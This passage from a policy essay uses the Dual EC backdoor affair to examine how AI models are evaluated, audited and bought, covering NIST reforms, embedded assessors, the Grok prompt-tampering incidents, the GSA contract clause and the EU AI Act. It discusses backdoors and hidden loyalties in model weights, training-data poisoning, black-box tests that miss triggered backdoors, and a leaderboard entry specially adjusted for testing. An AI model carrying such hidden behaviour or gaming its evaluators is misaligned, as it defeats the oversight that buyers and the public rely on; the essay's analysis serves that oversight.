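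- Felten wanted standards that leave no room for a backdoor, whoever writes them. Dual EC could have put its output through one more one-way step, which would have stopped an attacker from working back to the generator's state.
- Preneel wanted a public record of every comment from the NSA, and a scientific board to check NIST's main decisions. Ideally, he thought, the law should stop requiring NIST to coordinate with the NSA.
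- Lipner wanted NIST to track each objection the way software companies track bugs, so that it could not issue a standard while one remained unresolved.

Lipner also thought NIST should take serious conflicts with the NSA to the White House. Richey advised against appealing to higher levels of government unless everyone involved shared NIST's commitment to technical merit. Earlier practice partly supports her caution. Felten described a 1989 agreement under which a joint working group, half chosen by NIST and half by the NSA, reviewed NIST's plans before the public saw them. If the agencies could not settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could refer it to the secretaries of defence and commerce, and it could go as far as the president. NIST could not act in the meantime. Felten thought some people might have read this as an NSA veto. A 2010 version dropped the escalation procedure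 but kept the review before publication.

### What NIST changed

NIST withdrew Dual EC, as the reviewers recommended. *NIST Cryptographic Standards Program* (Romine, 2014) reports that by October 2014 NIST had also put its agreement with the NSA online and promised to acknowledge every NSA contribution. Romine, who ran the NIST laboratory responsible for cryptography, listed one new hire, one guest researcher and one faculty appointment, far short of Rivest's 40.

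In its February 2015 reply to the committee, NIST reported that it had directed an extra $6 million to cryptography and related security work. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for 24 people, but NIST also planned to spend some of the money on outside research. NIST promised to publish all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it. It also proposed to withdraw six old standards, including the Escrowed Encryption Standard of the 1990s, which let the government keep copies of users' keys.

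NIST rejected or softened other recommendations. It created a right of appeal, but only for complaints that it had not followed its procedures, so a suspected backdoor is not itself grounds for appeal. Felten had asked NIST to generate new elliptic curves in public, and Rivest had wanted it to tell users how to choose their own. NIST asked for comments and held a workshop instead. In 2023 it approved some newer curves from outside designers but kept the main curves with the unexplained NSA seeds.

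In March 2016, after two rounds of public comment, NIST finished its written procedures for choosing what to standardise, handling comments and maintaining standards until they are withdrawn. It promised to review and update the procedures at least every five years, but its account of the process, last updated in August 2025, mentions no edition after 2016. In 2021 NIST began checking its old cryptographic publications systematically, starting from their age and any reported problems. These checks matter because a standard can become unsafe without anyone changing it. DES, for example, remained a federal standard until 2005, years after people had built machines that could search all its keys.

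In 2015 Kelsey, who had helped write the standard that contained Dual EC, described several improvements to NIST's procedures, such as listing NSA co-authors as authors and keeping proper project records instead of relying on email. He asked whether they would stop another Dual EC and answered that "mostly they're not enough". Better procedures make honest mistakes less likely, but he thought NIST would also need more expertise of its own, a different relationship with the NSA and a culture that expected attacks if it was to resist a well-funded agency with people inside the standards committee.

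### Simon and Speck

The next major dispute over NSA designs took place at ISO. It concerned Simon and Speck, two small, fast ciphers that the NSA had published in 2013 for devices with little computing power, such as sensors. Kelsey's slides cited them as examples of a better approach, in which the NSA would take its algorithms to conferences and standards organisations instead of leaving NIST to vouch for them.

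Many national delegations at ISO were unwilling to trust the NSA, which had designed the ciphers. Menn reported for Reuters in September 2017 that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel feared that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. The agency said it firmly believed they were secure. It offered to drop all but the strongest versions, and its designers published more of their reasoning, but critics found the explanation incomplete. In April 2018 the ISO committee abandoned the proposal.

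Nobody had broken either cipher. The best public attacks on them, like those on AES, worked only on versions with fewer steps. The delegations asked the same question NIST had learned to ask after Dual EC, which was whether to standardise a design that could have a hidden weakness. ISO already had other ciphers for small devices, so it lost little by refusing these two.

This approach, applied strictly, would exclude good designs. The NSA also strengthened DES, and a committee that rejected everything from the agency would have rejected that help. A better test is whether the submitter can explain its choices well enough for outsiders to check them, and whether an alternative has a more open history. NIST later ran an open competition for cryptography suited to small devices. It received 57 submissions and in 2023 chose Ascon, designed by academic and industry cryptographers in Europe.

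Despite the rejection, a different ISO committee published standards later in 2018 for using Simon and Speck in radio tags, the small chips that identify goods and access cards. A review by one committee protects users only if other committees take it into account.

### Disputes over post-quantum cryptography

Bernstein, whose analysis of failed submissions appears above, has accused NIST of hiding the NSA's role in the post-quantum project. In March 2022 he requested NIST's records on the subject under the Freedom of Information Act. In August he sued, saying that NIST had not handed them over. NIST then began releasing documents in batches.

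Rob Joyce, then the NSA's director of cybersecurity, told Bloomberg in May 2022 that the new algorithms contained no backdoors. In 2023 Bernstein accused NIST of a serious error in estimating the security of the smallest version of Kyber. NIST's Dustin Moody told *New Scientist* that experts could reasonably differ, and that NIST respected Bernstein's opinion but disagreed with it.

The lawsuit shows a gap in the 2016 reforms, though not that anyone sabotaged a standard. NIST had promised to publish comments on its drafts, but the records Bernstein wanted included meetings and internal discussions from before a draft existed. A critic who has to sue for such records may get them only after the standard is in use.

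In 2025 the argument moved to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS. Browsers that use ML-KEM, as Kyber is now called, usually combine it with an older elliptic-curve method, so an attacker has to break both. The IETF's TLS working group considered a proposal to use ML-KEM alone. The NSA has said it has confidence in the new algorithms and does not require the combination in national security systems.

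Bernstein objected that the NSA was using the government's buying power to get weaker protection into a standard. By his count, 20 people supported taking up the proposal that spring, two supported it with conditions and seven opposed it. The IETF works by "rough consensus", which does not require everyone to agree, and the group's chairs ruled that it had been reached. Bernstein complained, and the official who supervised the chairs upheld their decision.

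Combining ML-KEM with the usual elliptic-curve method adds only 32 bytes to a public key of 1,184 bytes, or less than 3%. Google and Cloudflare had combined SIKE with such a curve in their experiment, so the discovery that an ordinary computer could break SIKE did not expose their users' messages. The curve would not protect against a large quantum computer, but it would help if somebody found a bug in the ML-KEM software or a way to break ML-KEM with ordinary computers.

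Supporters of the proposal replied that nobody would have to use ML-KEM alone, that the draft did not recommend it for general use, and that some customers wanted a simpler system. These are reasonable points, and many people with no connection to the NSA supported the draft. But an optional feature can matter a great deal if a large buyer requires it, and Dual EC was also only one of four options.

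### The US evaluation centre

NIST also houses the US government's main centre for evaluating AI models. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The latest name probably follows from a presidential order to call AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA rushing to obey that order.

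The centre's recent public work mainly concerns dangerous knowledge. With Scale AI, it developed 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best got about 67%. Models often answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private, so outsiders have to trust the company. Meta, which also develops models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

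Several reports in 2026 raised doubts about the centre's independence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the website The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) described a tiny organisation that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' version of the AP story, *AP sources* (2026), also cited sources who said a White House office had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

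The centre still makes some of its work public. Later that month, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on the centre's draft guidance about measuring uplift, the help a model gives someone beyond what they already know. The public has about three months, until 22 February, to reply. This is the kind of open consultation the 2014 reviewers wanted.

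The White House has been less open about its own testing rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that it finalised a voluntary framework in August for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. More than a month later it still had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There can be good reasons to keep particular hacking tests secret, but outsiders who cannot read the framework can't tell what it leaves out or whether the government applies it equally to every company.

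### Who can look for loyalty to the executive

An evaluator that answers to the president may be good at finding some secret loyalties and bad at finding others. In September 2025 the centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives roughly four times as often as American models did. The US government has more reason to look for loyalty to Beijing than for loyalty to an American president or cabinet secretary.

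*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a paper by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, bases its argument on this difference. It points out that every US government body now in a position to evaluate advanced models belongs to the executive branch. That branch also has great power over the companies that make these models, because it buys their products, approves exports of the chips they need and enforces competition law against them. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million.

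A company whose business depends on an evaluator's approval may learn what the evaluator likes and train its models accordingly, without any official ordering it to plant anything. The evaluator could use the same access to check a model's behaviour or to influence it. The foundation cites the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts as evidence that governments of either party can be tempted to do this. Two courts found that pressure probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

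The foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the president's control, either in the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, or as a new body. It would test the models the government uses, report to Congress and publish what it could. In the meantime, the foundation wants independent researchers to start testing the commercial versions, which congressional offices also use. Companies might welcome this, because if an official pressed a company to plant a hidden loyalty in its model, the company could truthfully answer that outsiders would probably find it.

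That last argument is too optimistic about the tests. Auditors who could only question a model have mostly failed to find hidden aims, and the foundation itself cites an experiment in which only auditors with the weights and training data succeeded. An independent evaluator with too little access would give false reassurance, so it would need a legal right to examine weights, and probably training records, which companies guard closely.

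The Constitution also limits what the GAO could do. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that the head of the GAO could not exercise executive power, because Congress can remove that official. The GAO could therefore test a model and publish a warning, but Congress could probably not let it forbid an agency to use the model. The executive branch might also refuse to show the GAO classified systems, where a hidden loyalty could do the most harm.

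Congress also has its own interests, and might want to avoid an embarrassing result if one party controls both it and the White House, or be too eager for one if it is hostile to the president. There is no agreed test for being "loyal to the law", because officials and judges often disagree about what the law requires. An evaluator would do better to test narrower claims, such as whether a model summarises evidence of misconduct equally well when the officials' names change.

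These objections count against relying on one new body, but they don't justify the present arrangement. NIST and the NSA were both part of the executive branch when NIST decided to trust the NSA's constants. Outside reviewers got involved only after a leak, and even then they had to wait for the NSA to clear documents. If two evaluators answered to different branches, a saboteur would have to mislead or control both.

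### Assessors inside AI companies

Some developers have started letting outside assessors work inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop ways to examine what happens inside them.

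| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for delays |

Anthropic's terms give METR more freedom to follow an unexpected clue, which is useful because an agreed scope may exclude the place where the problem is. But Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's terms bring in more organisations with different skills, so they are less likely to all miss the same problem. Delaying publication can be reasonable while a company fixes a dangerous flaw, but it can also push bad news past a product launch, so the length of the delay matters.

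Even a narrow right to redact can remove much of the evidence. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers could still see METR's conclusion and its statement that evidence was missing, but they could not check the reasoning the way cryptographers can check a published attack on a cipher.

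METR also criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the speed-up, which is some evidence that the assessors can disagree with their host in public. Publishing a finding that seriously hurt the company's sales would be stronger evidence, but nobody has yet tested whether they could do that.

Anthropic compares its METR assessors to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. METR has more freedom to publish than bank examiners, who usually keep their findings confidential. But bank examiners have a legal right to see the bank's records, and the bank cannot remove them. The METR assessors have only the rights in their agreements, and they may soften a report to keep their access. Agreements could reduce this risk by running for a fixed term and by letting assessors announce that a company has ended their access or refused them a document.

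Neither arrangement guarantees that anyone will look for secret loyalties. An assessor with six people and a long list of risks has to choose which to test for, and a company is likely to care more about some risks than others. A government buyer could ask which hidden behaviours the assessors tested for, what access they had and what the company removed from the report.

### xAI's account of the Grok incident

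In May 2025, a change at xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, exposed a hidden instruction to millions of people. For several hours on 14 May, Grok answered questions on the social network X about unrelated subjects, such as baseball, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Elon Musk, who controlled xAI, had often made similar claims.

The cause was not in Grok's weights. Developers normally add a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives along with each user's question. xAI said the next day that somebody had made an unauthorised change to this prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had got around the company's usual review. xAI promised three remedies:

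1. It would publish Grok's system prompts, so that anyone could read and criticise them.
2. It would add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review.
3. It would set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

xAI explained the failure far faster than NIST did. Its account appeared within about two days, while NIST took ten months from the first press reports to the committee's recommendations. Speed was possible because the change was short, recent and written in ordinary language. Engineers could find it, remove it and see Grok's behaviour return to normal. With a backdoor in the weights, they might not have known where to start.

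In other respects, xAI's account falls well short of the 2014 review. xAI investigated itself and brought in no outside experts. It did not name the person responsible, explain the motive or say how one person could get around its own review process. NIST's reviewers could not establish the NSA's motive either, but they published the evidence they had, said what they had not seen and disagreed with one another in public. Readers of xAI's statement had only the account of the company whose controls had failed.

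The 2014 reviewers also looked for a pattern by examining some of NIST's older standards, and they told NIST to check the rest. A similar review of xAI would have started with an incident in February 2025, when users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who made the change without asking. If the company had fixed its review process then, the change in May should have been much harder to make.

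Publishing the prompts was the most useful remedy. It gave outsiders some evidence that did not depend on xAI's explanation, although it did not prevent a second failure. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. People could read in the published prompt that xAI had recently told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and they could see the company delete that line. xAI later blamed a change, active for 16 hours, to other software that fed instructions to Grok.

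Outsiders still can't confirm that Grok receives the published prompt, or that no other software adds to it. An assessor inside the company could make unannounced comparisons between the published prompt and the one in use, and check the record of who approved each change. These checks would take little computing power and no new science. They would catch the kind of tampering that xAI described, but not a preference that somebody had trained into the weights.

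## What purchasing and certification rules now require

METR's staff at Anthropic can see what their agreement allows, and an ordinary customer sees much less. But a large customer can refuse to buy unless the supplier accepts its tests. The US government now does this through a contract clause that the General Services Administration (GSA), its central purchasing agency, brought into force on 19 October 2026. The European Union will instead require suppliers of certain AI systems to show that the systems meet legal standards before selling them, but it has postponed this requirement until at least December 2027.

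### The GSA clause

GSA issued the clause through a policy memo, RGO-2026-01, as a class deviation, a standing exception to its own purchasing regulations. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause stays in force until GSA withdraws it or, after another round of public comment, replaces it with a formal regulation. Contracting officers, who sign contracts for agencies, may also add it to existing contracts.

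The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. It does not cover models that a contractor uses only internally. The clause overrides the supplier's terms of service.

The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out that the tests cover the system as the supplier has configured it for government users, and that the supplier must use its best efforts to provide the tools for running them. A supplier therefore can't offer a specially adjusted version for testing, as Meta did when it entered Llama 4 in a public ranking.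 But the tests are still black-box tests, which are very unlikely to expose a backdoor whose trigger the tester doesn't know.

The government can also suspend use of a model at any time. Earlier drafts allowed a suspension only until the supplier had dealt with "performance issues", which implied that such issues had to exist. An agency that receives a warning like Shumow and Ferguson's about Dual EC can now stop using a model without proving that anyone planted a backdoor. It could also suspend a model for political reasons, and the supplier would have little to dispute.

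If a supplier identifies a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes its model less accurate, it must tell the government within seven calendar days. The seven days start when the supplier identifies the problem, so if an update on 1 March makes a model worse and the supplier notices on 1 June, it has until 8 June to report the change. A dishonest supplier would not report a deliberate change, so the rule mainly helps with honest mistakes.

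When a supplier replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the government use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. How much an agency learns in that time depends on how many test cases it has. Suppose the old model fails 2% of the agency's cases and the new one fails 3%. With 500 cases, the old model would fail about 10 and the new one 15, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. With 3,000 cases, the failures would be 60 and 90, and chance would produce a gap at least that large only 1 or 2% of the time.

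Many contractors resell or build on a model that another company controls. If that company retires the model, the contractor only has to notify the government within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. The government might then have no period when both versions are available.

The clause also requires a summary of an AI agent's recorded actions, including which model handled each request, what sources it retrieved and which people had access, as far as the system does and records these things. According to Zava, the clause describes this summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The summary could still help investigators after a failure. If an agent sends a file to the wrong place, for example, the summary might show that it first retrieved a web page containing a malicious instruction.

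### Checking the supplier's suppliers

A contractor must use its best efforts to vet subcontractors that work on the model and handle government data. It must show that it has done so through contract terms, records of its checks, and signed statements from the subcontractors (attestations). It must tell the contracting officer about any material violation within 72 hours of learning of it.

An attestation is weak evidence against sabotage, because a saboteur would sign it too. The CAESAR competition asked for similar statements, but it also made designers publish their reasoning. Under the GSA clause, the public does not normally see the contractor's checks. A signed statement does make it easier to hold the subcontractor responsible if someone later discovers a lie.

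Contractors do not have to pass the clause's requirements on origin, ownership and foreign control down to fully open models or open-source components. This exception does not cover open-weight models. To count as fully open under the clause, a model must come with its training data, code and weights, and its validation and testing data.

This distinction makes technical sense, because outsiders can search a fully open model's data and repeat its training. But the clause exempts a model if people could inspect it, whether or not anyone has. Brainpool's curves came with a published procedure too, and for years nobody noticed that it did not produce most of them. Poisoned documents could also go unnoticed in a fully open model's public data.

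### How the clause changed

GSA published two drafts for comment before issuing the final version. The first, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and was much broader.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, unless their role is incidental | Products the government buys in which a language model is a material feature |
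| Foreign AI | Prohibited, including components | Contractors must "maximize" use of models under US control; incidental foreign components allowed | Exception for fully open models and open-source components |
| Neutrality | "Unbiased AI Principles" | Same term, with more detail on how suppliers might introduce bias | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective |
| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes performance issues | Same | At any time |
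| Cost of removing a model after termination for cause | Supplier pays reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage left blank | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The March ban on foreign components would have been very hard to apply. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of an American company's model that relies on data labeled by workers in Kenya, open-source components from research laboratories around the world, and chips made in Taiwan. The June draft replaced the ban with criteria about who controls the model and whether a foreign government could force that party to compromise it.

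According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA also asked commenters whether that draft clause dealt adequately with foreign owners who could covertly change a model's outputs or decisions while the contracting company stayed the same. But under the same draft, suppliers need not disclose source code, weights or trade secrets. Without the weights or an earlier copy of the model, an agency has little chance of noticing a subtle change.

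Both drafts let the government keep its tests secret. Secrecy makes the tests harder to game, but nobody outside the government can tell whether officials apply them unevenly. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) notes one improvement in June: before ending a contract for bias, the government would have to give the supplier enough information to understand the decision and fix the problem. GSA could go further by publishing its tests after it retires them.

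The consultation was fairly open. More than 75 organisations and people commented on the June draft, and GSA changed the clause substantially in response, but it did not plan to publish a line-by-line comparison of the changes. The July edition of GSA's memo *RGO-2026-01* (2026) suggested that readers use AI tools to compare the old and new text of its regulations.

### The order behind the clause

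The language about bias comes from an executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It also directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, to avoid, where practicable, requiring suppliers to disclose model weights. OMB issued guidance in December 2025 on the documents suppliers must provide.

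Two OMB memoranda from April 2025 also shaped the clause. M-25-21 requires agencies to assess the impact of their more consequential uses of AI. M-25-22 covers how agencies buy AI, and GSA cited it for its definition of "American AI Systems".

The order mainly targets political slant, but people disagree about what counts as slant. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted GSA's removal of most references to the principles with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). She called the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Suppliers must still provide documents about the principles on request, because GSA cannot cancel a presidential order.

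Civil society groups worried that officials could use the clause to put political pressure on suppliers. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and fears that the phrase could become a pretext for rejecting a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final version leaves less room for this than the drafts did, but still leaves some.

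Secret tests increase the risk that suppliers will train their models to please the evaluator. GSA could reduce that risk by testing narrower claims, such as equal treatment of officials from both parties, and publishing how large a difference it permits.

### Who should answer for a model

Suppliers' main objection was that the June draft made the wrong companies responsible. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, called the idea that it could answer for models it does not control "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption" and urged GSA to withdraw the rule (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models, objected that the draft would impose duties on publishers that have no relationship with the government and never receive its data. PSC (2026), an association of government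 contractors, called these duties unworkable for open-weight developers.

Nvidia proposed that obligations should apply to whoever handles the data instead of to the model's author. GSA largely accepted this, and the final clause defines a subcontractor as a company that handles government data. The rule works well for privacy, since a publisher that never receives a document cannot leak it, but badly for hidden weaknesses. The NSA did not need to handle the data of RSA's customers to supply the constants in Dual EC, and the publisher of a model can plant a backdoor without seeing a customer's requests.

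A publisher that only posts open weights online therefore seems to fall outside the definition of a subcontractor, which leaves the contractor responsible for the model. The contractor can examine the weights or choose a different model, but it has no right to the training data and may know little more than the agency does.

In July, Nvidia and more than 230 other companies had also signed a letter defending open-weight models, arguing that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. In August, White House officials said the government would, for now, review only closed models for security risks. Outsiders can examine open weights without the government's help, but current scanners miss many kinds of backdoor, and no one is required to run them.

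### Excluding a supplier

A government that cannot tell whether a model is safe may instead decide not to trust the supplier. A separate supply-chain clause in GSA (2026) allows the agency to remove products or end contracts over foreign ownership or security risks. Several governments have excluded AI companies since 2025 but have published little technical evidence about the models.

In early 2026 the US government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its limits on their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls this a "very public breakup". Shortly afterward, GSA released the first draft of its AI clause, which would have stopped models from refusing requests because of a supplier's own policies. The Defense Department designated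 Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Government lawyers argued that the company might alter or disable its models during a military operation. Buyers can reasonably worry about this with any supplier that controls a model remotely, but the argument is not a finding that Anthropic had hidden anything in a model.

The outcome was the opposite for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. The Defense Department keeps a list of companies it considers Chinese military companies and restricts contracts involving them. In July 2026, DOD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) told contracting officers not to apply the restriction to Alibaba on the basis of its listing. The listing and the exception concern the company's status and are not evidence about what its models contain.

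Governments that restricted the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025 gave more varied reasons. Australia banned its products from government devices in February, citing an unacceptable security risk, but did not publish the analysis behind the decision. In April, South Korea's privacy regulator published a technical finding that DeepSeek's app had sent prompts to a company in China without users' consent. A buyer that runs DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own machines would avoid that data transfer, but would still get any backdoor in the weights.

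Excluding a supplier takes little effort and requires no method for finding backdoors. ISO's committee also rejected Simon and Speck when no attack on them was known, but it considered the designers' explanations first. A government that excludes suppliers by nationality alone may reject a harmless model from abroad and accept one that an American insider has tampered with. It also gives suppliers no way to win back trust by disclosing more.

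### EU conformity assessment

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use. Its strictest rules for permitted uses cover "high-risk" systems. These include software that screens job applicants, assesses credit or helps the police evaluate evidence, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts. Before selling such a system, the supplier must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements.

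The supplier usually does this assessment itself:

| System | Who performs the assessment |
|---|---|
| Most high-risk uses, including hiring, education and credit | The supplier |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The supplier, if it fully follows recognised European standards; otherwise an outside assessor |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | Whoever those rules require, often an outside assessor |

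The outside assessors are called notified bodies. They are usually private companies that a national authority has approved, and the supplier pays them. For some biometric systems used by police or immigration authorities, a public regulator does the assessment instead.

The Act requires suppliers to document much more than the GSA clause does. Their technical file must explain the main design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them, and describe where the training data came from and how the supplier selected it. Suppliers must give this file to regulators on request but do not have to make it public. The Act also requires suitable measures against data poisoning and against tampering with any pre-trained model the supplier builds on.

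A notified body gets access to the training and test data where it needs them. It can also examine the trained model, including its weights, but only after it has tried all other reasonable ways of checking and found them insufficient. This order is backwards for hidden behaviour, because the black-box checks that come first are the most likely to miss it. A supplier that assesses itself faces no outside examination at this stage.

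Certificates from notified bodies last up to four or five years, depending on the type of system. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but the supplier can make some changes without one if it described them in advance. If a supplier updates a model every few months, how often the model needs a new assessment will depend on which changes count as substantial.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European standards that suppliers would have used to show compliance were not ready. A company buying hiring software therefore cannot rely on the procedure yet.

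Developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models inside many of these products, have had separate duties since August 2025. They must give technical information to companies that build on their models and publish a summary of the content they trained on, but that summary is far too coarse to reveal a few hundred poisoned documents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must then test it against deliberate attacks and report serious incidents. A model with 405 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens is well above that threshold, at about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token.

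A supplier may have to satisfy American and European rules at once. GSA's March draft would have required contractors to disclose whether they had modified a system to comply with foreign rules, and the June draft called for 30 days' notice of any such change. A developer that changed its model to meet the AI Act would have had to report the change to its American customers.

### Lessons from computer security certification

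Governments have certified complex software before, with mixed results. In 1983 the US Defense Department published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for rating the security of computer systems. NSA staff often took years to evaluate a product against these criteria. Windows NT 3.5 received the C2 rating, which many agencies wanted, in July 1995, two months after Microsoft had released the next version. The rating applied only to computers with no network connection.

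An agency that bought the rated version got an older product, and an agency that connected it to a network no longer had the configuration that the evaluators had checked. AI buyers have to choose between a rated version and a newer one more often, because developers replace models so quickly. A certifier could reduce the delay by focusing on what has changed since the last version. That works for software when engineers can list the changed lines, but further training can alter billions of weights slightly, and nobody can tell what those changes do by looking at them.

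In the late 1990s an international scheme called the Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book. The supplier writes a "security target", which describes what its product protects and against what threats, then pays a licensed laboratory to check the product against it. Buyers often look only at the resulting assurance level, a number from 1 to 7 that indicates how thoroughly the laboratory checked, not how ambitious the supplier's claims were.

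Windows 2000 reached level 4 in October 2002, but the requirements it met assumed that users were not hostile and that any attempts to break in would be casual. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and its successor, Windows XP. The certificate accurately described what the laboratory had checked, but it was of little use to anyone who wanted to know whether the system was safe to connect to the internet.

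A supplier of an AI model could get a similar certificate by choosing easy claims. It might claim that its model refuses a fixed list of dangerous requests, and pass without anyone looking for a backdoor. Buyers could prevent this by writing the claims themselves, as groups of governments did under the Common Criteria when they agreed on standard requirements for each type of product.

Paying the laboratory creates another problem, because a supplier can take its business to a more lenient one. Even a strict laboratory can miss a serious flaw. The German company Infineon made security chips that had passed both Common Criteria evaluation and NIST's validation, and whose software generated keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method. An RSA key depends on two large secret prime numbers. In 2017 researchers led by a group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that Infineon's software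 picked only primes of the form

p = kM + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is the product of many small primes, and k and a are random. For a 512-bit key, this left about 2⁹⁹ possible primes instead of roughly 2²⁴⁷, and the pattern made the key much easier to break. Longer keys in common use were also vulnerable, at greater cost. Estonia had to update or replace the certificates on roughly 750,000 identity cards.

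Infineon had not published its method. The researchers discovered the pattern by collecting large numbers of keys from the chips and looking for regularities. This black-box testing found what certification had missed, partly because the pattern, unlike a triggered backdoor, was present in every key the software made.

### What private buyers can ask for

Few companies have GSA's bargaining power, but many of its terms would suit a private contract. Zava recommends asking when the evaluation window for a new model begins and how the buyer will access both versions, then trying out each right during a pilot. A buyer should also prepare its own tests in advance and check that its testing tools will still work when it needs them. In September 2026, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November. OpenAI had scheduled its own evaluation tools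 to shut down the same day, so a company that used that Claude model and relied on those tools to compare models would have had to replace both at once.

Anyone who downloads a model can ask for signed weights. The developer signs a list of the files' hashes with a secret key. The buyer checks the signature with the developer's public key, then compares the listed hashes with those of the downloaded files. This reliably detects tampering with the files after the developer signs them, for example on a download site. Free software for signing models exists, and the check takes minutes.

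However, a signature proves only who released the file. Juniper's official updates contained the intruder's constant for three years, and signing them would have certified the tampered version as genuine. Customers of closed models never receive a file to check. They could ask the supplier to state the hash of the weights behind each answer. If the supplier reported honestly, the hashes would show when the weights changed, but only someone inside the company could confirm that they were correct.

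A provenance record is more informative. It lists the model the developer started from, the data and code used at each stage, and who approved each step. Naver Cloud's use of a component from Alibaba would clearly have belonged in such a record. The buyer could require the developer to sign the record at release and keep the underlying files for several years. Investigators could then search the training data after a failure, even if the developer had refused to share it at sale.

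Buyers can also ask to see reports by outside assessors, including passages the developer removed before publication. A developer worried about helping competitors might show those passages to a customer under a confidentiality agreement. The customer would want the assessor to confirm the copy is complete. Smaller companies often use the same few models, so they could split the cost of a shared assessment.

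Suppliers may refuse some of these requests, but a refusal still helps the buyer decide how to restrict the model. A buyer that cannot get training records or access to the weights can keep the model away from payments and security systems, or require a second model's approval before the first one acts.

### The four practices and the current rules

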